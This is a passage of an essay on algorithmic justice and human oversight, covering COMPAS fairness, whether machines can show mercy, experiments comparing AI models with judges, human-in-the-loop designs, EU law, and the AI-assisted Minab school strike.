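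COMPAS did meet another standard of fairness, called calibration. A tool is calibrated if the same score means the same chance of reoffending in every group. This can conflict with equal false positive rates. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 60 percent of those a tool flags go on to reoffend, along with 20 percent of those it does not flag. If 400 people in the first group reoffend, the tool must have flagged 500, including 200 of the 600 who did not reoffend (33 percent). If 300 people in the second group reoffend, it must have flagged 250, including 100 of the 700 who did not (14 percent). A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are flagged more than twice as often in the first group. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and whether the recorded difference between the groups reflects behavior or policing.

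Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks this approach is too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Jailing people before trial because of their predicted risk means locking them up for crimes they have not committed, which some philosophers regard as a failure to treat them as responsible agents. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Because a system can wrong every group equally, comparing groups does not reveal either problem.

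He thinks the approach spread partly because it gave engineers a clean mathematical problem, let lawyers apply existing discrimination law, and seemed less threatening to companies than reform. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers edited a bookshelf into the background. In the Netherlands, an automated system accused people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. The harm there came largely from a lack of procedural protections. Narayanan notes that such systems often rely on flawed data and give people no way to appeal.

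So a system needs more than accuracy and equal error rates to be legitimate. But most of Narayanan's objections apply to human officials too, since a judge who detains someone as dangerous is also acting on a crime that has not happened. A state could provide explanations and appeals without employing human judges. Frank Pasquale, in his Jotwell review, asks whether a robot judge would still offend human dignity once reformers had fixed its data and biases.

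### Can a machine be merciful?

In 2023 Henderson and Brennan-Marquez gave a new answer to the accuracy-first view. Their article follows the philosophy of criminal justice from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They argue that role-reversibility "facilitates mercy", that mercy is central to a humane legal system, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

The ancient sources give mixed support to the idea that role-reversibility encourages mercy. Seneca's *On Mercy* says that we have all done wrong, some more seriously than others, and a judge who remembers this may well punish less. But Seneca addressed the work to the emperor Nero, whom no court was likely to try. Kings and presidents, who traditionally hold the power to pardon, are also among the people least likely to change places with a prisoner, so mercy can exist without role-reversibility.

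In his February 2026 lecture, Brennan-Marquez separates justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. This lets him concede that machines may make outcomes more consistent and more just. He could even accept Thomsen's claim in *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020) that well-designed software would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. UConn Law describes the merciful part of judgment as "far harder to automate", a weaker claim than the article's "impossible". The wording may be the law school's, but the weaker claim is easier to defend.

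The stronger claim requires a step from "rules cannot explain mercy" to "a machine cannot show it". A program that applies written criteria would be following a rule each time it reduced a sentence, but a model trained on past acts of leniency could imitate them without anyone having stated a rule. *The Compassionate Computer* (Dagan and Baron, 2022), a first attempt to work mercy into algorithmic sentencing, distinguishes "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy. Roughly, justice mercy adjusts a sentence to what justice requires for this particular person, and pure mercy goes beyond anything justice requires. Justice mercy seems like something a model could learn.

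Even pure mercy has features that are easy to reproduce. A state could program a sentencing system to halve one sentence in every hundred at random. The prisoners would not deserve the reductions, and no fact about them would explain who got one, so the reductions would fit the lecture's description of mercy. Most people would call them luck, though. Mercy also seems to require someone who had good grounds to punish, understood the person in front of them and chose to hold back. If that is what mercy means, then Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right about any machine that cannot care what happens to people. But they are right by definition, and a prisoner might reasonably prefer a short sentence from a machine to a long one from a person capable of mercy.

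Volokh anticipated this objection. He quotes a 1968 song by Yuliy Kim honoring two defense lawyers who represented Soviet dissidents. The singer reproaches the judges for failing to understand other people even though they are people themselves. Volokh grants that nobody calls a machine wise or merciful. But he says that if people want compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, the expert panel can grade opinions for compassion, and the program's may score higher.

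His reply works better for compassion than for mercy. When an opinion persuades the panel that a hard childhood calls for a shorter sentence, the panel has concluded that the shorter sentence is right, so the leniency can be explained as justice. But if leniency is undeserved, there is no right answer for the panel to recognize.

It is hard to know how much of a judge's work the 2023 argument protects. Markosian (2013), in *Two Puzzles About Mercy*, reports that people have "wildly divergent intuitions" about which cases count as mercy. Perry, in *Mercy*, points out that the law treats pardons, but not judges' lenient sentences, as acts of mercy. Courtroom leniency usually comes with reasons that sentencing law already recognizes, such as youth, illness or remorse. If pure mercy belongs mostly to pardons, the argument is a stronger case against automating the decisions of presidents and governors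 than those of judges.

### What judges do with sympathy

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have tested whether models respond to sympathy as judges do. In *Judge AI* (2025), they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a mock appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment.

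Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts, but always as legally irrelevant.

*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on which state's law applied to a claim by a passenger injured in a car accident. The researchers varied whether the court had to use a firm rule or a flexible standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 got the law right every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. However, the researchers counted any departure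 from the law as an error, and a flexible standard may allow more than one answer.

Posner does not conclude that the models are better judges. In an April 2026 lecture covered in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions but omit much of what influenced the judge. The 2025 summary, which Claude drafted and the authors lightly edited, goes further and treats judges' departures from the rules as essential to judging.

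That is a lot to infer from what experienced people do, since experience can also entrench bad habits. A judge who is more lenient with a sympathetic defendant is, by comparison, harsher on an unsympathetic one. The experiment cannot show whether the judges were showing mercy or just ruling for the person they liked.

The models' formalism also does not prove that they cannot respond to a plea. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political outlooks and collected 432,000 decisions. The assigned outlook strongly affected how severe the jurors were. Defendants' emotional appeals sometimes counted against them, because the simulated jurors could take emotion as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. Wu found similar patterns in research on human juries. It would be odd to call this mercy, but the defendants' statements certainly affected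 the models' decisions.

### Who gets mercy?

The late criminal law scholar Dan Markel criticized mercy because he was committed to equal treatment under the law. Hessick (2026) has "serious reservations" about making equality a primary goal in punishment. A simple argument for Hessick's view is that refusing mercy to one prisoner because another did not receive it makes punishment more equal but helps nobody.

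This is less comforting if mercy follows a pattern. *Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that once people see someone as a stranger, they find it harder to recognize when that person merits mercy. This is a particular problem for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. If judges show mercy because they can imagine themselves on trial, they will probably find it easiest when the defendant resembles them, so the attitude that is supposed to make mercy possible would also make it unequal.

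A machine's leniency would be easier to check, since testers can rerun a case with only the defendant's race changed. Volokh observes that nobody can reliably do this with a human judge. A state that wanted leniency to reach strangers as often as friends would have some reason to prefer the machine, even if its leniency did not count as mercy.

Mercy also seems to conflict with Brennan-Marquez's earlier demand that officials explain themselves. He might say that the state owes an explanation only when it burdens someone, and that leniency burdens nobody. But a prisoner who asks for mercy and is refused has as much interest in the reasons as Lyra had when the police ransacked her apartment.

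A better answer is that an explanation need not be a rule. Gray's *Mercy in Context* describes mercy as judging people within the story of their lives, including past and present hardship, much as a reader judges a character in a novel. A judge could tell that story in open court without promising the same sentence to the next defendant with a similar past. This fits well with *Plausible Cause*, in which police also had to give an account of particular facts.

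But the more completely a judge can explain her mercy, the less reason there is to doubt that a model given the same story could reach the same sentence. If she can explain very little, neither she nor anyone else can easily tell her mercy from favoritism. In that case, the best reason for leaving the choice to her may be that she can be blamed for it. Similarly, in cases that could go either way, Posner wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

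## Real and apparent human involvement

Blaming an official for a decision makes sense only if the official could have decided differently. The other reasons for keeping a human involved also depend on this, since a person with no power over the outcome cannot show mercy or exercise judgment. Brennan-Marquez discussed this problem in *Strange Loops* (2019), which he wrote with Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, two scholars of information technology.

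Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a person as in the loop if she has some meaningful influence over particular cases, even if she can only move a case up the queue or give it more resources. Programmers and people who label training data do not count, because they never deal with an individual case. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues then distinguish whether a human has this influence from whether one appears to have it, two questions that people usually treat as one.

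| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to have influence** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a motor-vehicle clerk cannot depart from the rules |
| **No human appears to have influence** | Faux automation: remote workers steer a robot that seems to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery picks the winner |

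The clerk in their example tells a driver that she needs a paper insurance card to register her car, that the digital card on her phone is not accepted, and that there are no exceptions. Because the clerk is a person, the driver may think a good argument could change the result, but the clerk has no authority to change it. Connecticut later began to accept digital cards, which they say made the system more forgiving without making it more human. The label comes from design, where a skeuomorph is an ornament left over from an older version of something, such as the shutter click on a phone camera.

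This example does not depend on AI, since a state can remove human judgment just by writing strict rules for its own staff. The example also shows that role-reversibility is not enough by itself. The clerk may have to register a car at the same counter next year, but that does not help a driver if the clerk cannot decide anything.

Faux automation is the opposite case. Delivery robots that Kiwibot tested in Berkeley looked autonomous, but workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds. Google's Duplex, an assistant that made reservations by telephone, combined both kinds of mismatch. Google first demonstrated it without telling the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Google later admitted that humans had started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and stepped into about 15 percent of the others.

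Either mismatch can mislead people about whether and how they can contest a decision. The driver wastes her effort on a clerk who cannot help. When human reviewers remove posts but social media users think software did it, the users may demand less automation, even though better software might be the remedy.

The public also cannot deliberate about whether machines should do a job without knowing whether machines already do it. A familiar human face may lead people to accept automation they would otherwise reject. Hidden workers can make automation look more capable than it is, and they are easier to mistreat because they are unseen. The blood-testing company Theranos committed fraud by secretly having technicians run tests on other companies' equipment because its own machines did not work.

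Brennan-Marquez and colleagues still see some value in a human appearance. It can make an unfamiliar system easier to use, and many people want a human to deliver grave medical news even if a machine made the prognosis. Elderly people may feel better cared for by a robot that seems human, and the authors allow that this could justify keeping the appearance permanently. But they insist that nobody can weigh such benefits against the harms of deception without knowing about the deception. A legislature debating care robots can easily know about it, but this is harder for a patient whose comfort depends on forgetting it.

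These benefits are reasons to have a human visible in the process, but not to have a human make the decision. A court that wanted only these benefits could employ a human receptionist and let a machine decide the cases.

### Can people oversee machines?

Governments usually promise that the human will have real influence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that make some version of this promise. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that in every case policymakers assumed, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms.

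An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every output without reading it, which Green calls skeuomorphic humanity. Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem, because they often use it badly. They follow incorrect advice from machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and also reject correct advice. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

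Explanations may make oversight worse. In some experiments, they led people to trust an algorithm's wrong recommendations more, including when the explanations were unrelated to how it worked. A judge who got the reasons she wanted from the Contraband Detector might become too willing to sign warrants based on its output.

Green sees a contradiction in agencies adopting algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, then asking the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. The Wisconsin court that let judges consult risk scores upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. But risk scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

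Even when oversight fails, it can protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green would therefore place the main check on the institution before it uses an algorithm. An agency would have to explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this one is trustworthy, and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm's use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm handle most of the decision-making where little discretion is needed. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion, humans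 would make it, and they would use a trustworthy algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

More recent evidence from courts gives less reason to fear rubber-stamping. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal justice and find no sign that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing declined over time. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at using facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

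Both reviews evaluate oversight mainly by its results, whereas Brennan-Marquez's case is meant to hold even if human involvement makes the results worse. A judge who overrules good advice for a bad reason is still making the decision, and people can still blame her for it. Green's evidence on bad overrides therefore describes a drawback that Brennan-Marquez would have to accept. Automation bias is a more direct problem for his case, because an official who defers to the system without noticing is no longer exercising judgment.

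Part of the difficulty is that "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify them using oracle machines, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine can pause and ask an outside source for an answer, and here the outside source is a person. The authors count "real queries", meaning questions whose answers can change which outputs are still possible:

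- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries, and the person can only stop the machine.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, and the person's answer is the final output.
- In involved interaction there are several, perhaps with no limit set in advance, so the person and the machine take turns.

A route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, a list to choose from, or a series of questions about where and when to travel. Chiodo and colleagues prefer the series of questions because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. They concede that this design also makes it harder to work out whose input caused a bad result.

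The number of queries a person answers does not determine how much power they have in practice. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no queries could in principle be replaced by a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. Both would give the person the same formal power, but nobody could use a list that long.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while under trivial monitoring. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver was allegedly watching a phone. Chiodo and colleagues report that the driver bore criminal and civil liability and the company bore none. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure.

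Oversight may be harder still with general-purpose AI. A person can check a narrow tool's output against the wider context, but a language model may take over the analysis the person would have used to check its output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that proper review then takes up the time the agency hoped to save. Review can still be worth the time. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a participant from the British public sector describes a social worker who had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, summarize an assessment. She read the summary and found it was badly wrong. If she hadn't checked, her client might have received the wrong care plan.

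She caught the mistake by checking the case herself, which busy offices are tempted to stop doing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. It recommends reserving such approval for high stakes and vulnerable people, and having humans monitor the rest for exceptions.

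### The European rules

European law deals with sham involvement more directly than most. The right to avoid solely automated decisions, which Huq examined, comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Organizations can rely on exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people can then usually ask for a human to intervene. In 2018 guidance, European regulators warned that organizations could not escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

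The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a less obvious case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have held the lender's employee responsible while the lender blamed SCHUFA's score. Chiodo and colleagues see the case as one in which endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring. They suggest that asking the lender's staff more questions during the process would have helped, though a busy employee could answer those automatically too.

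Lenders can rely on a score to varying degrees, and Green's evidence suggests that people often do not notice how much a score has influenced them. A court may therefore need to look at how often lenders depart from the score and whether they had good reason to.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement.

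Article 22 protects people from decisions in which no human played a real part, while Article 14 is meant to ensure that a human could intervene, whether or not anyone does. Neither depends on who the human is, so a well-trained official who is never at risk of a similar decision can satisfy both.

### Control without reversibility

The demand for meaningful human control has the same gap. It became prominent in debates on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the phrase without agreeing on its meaning. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

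The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to attack a building because it is a barracks, the system should not attack the building once it has become a school. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

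Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision, so a fully automatic system could meet both. A system with a human operator could also fail both. Uber's designers, for example, had not programmed its car to classify a jaywalking pedestrian, so the car did not respond properly to an obvious reason to brake. The driver was there to take responsibility but received a warning only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which left almost no time to act.

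These conditions concern how a system relates to the people who run it. Brennan-Marquez also asks how those people relate to everyone the system affects. Suppose a country's visa system follows its officials' policy exactly, and the officials understand the system and accept responsibility for every refusal. The system is under meaningful human control, but it is not role-reversible, because the officials, as citizens, will never need a visa to enter their own country, and the applicants cannot hold the officials' jobs.

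Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the relevant moral reasons include the applicants' interests. The officials would still decide how much those interests count. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related objection that research on human oversight concentrates too much on the operator. It argues that the person subject to a decision also needs room to understand, question and reshape it.

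Sparks and Jayaram take reversibility to mean that the person judged can blame the judge. If that is what it means, Brennan-Marquez's addition is smaller, because the tracing condition already requires someone who accepts that others may blame them. The condition does not, however, require that the applicants can find out who that person is.

### The Minab strike

A strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether anyone had control. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, explosives destroyed the primary school during an attack on the surrounding compound, which included a Revolutionary Guard base. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran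 war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, but US officials have told reporters that it was. They attributed the strike partly to outdated intelligence. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

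Reports conflict over AI's role. In March, sources quoted in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed human analysts who had missed or failed to record public evidence of the school. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets did not know. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

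Anthropic's Claude model supplied information to Maven, but Amnesty International USA quotes the company's head, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". The retired general David Petraeus believes this too. Even if they are right, the human may have had little real influence. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to check whether targets are legitimate. If the targeting data still showed a military building, the system also failed the tracking condition, whoever gave the final approval.

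Another report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relays claims by CNN's sources that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, despite alerts in the targeting platform. If these claims are true, humans were really involved, had a real choice and made a terrible decision.

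Better control might have saved the children, but it would not have made the decision role-reversible, because they had no place in the political community whose officials chose the targets. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base role-reversibility on self-government among citizens, so it is unclear how their argument would apply to foreigners in a war. The concern about sham involvement applies more easily. While the findings remain secret, neither the families nor American voters can tell whether someone weighed the evidence or merely approved a target on a list.
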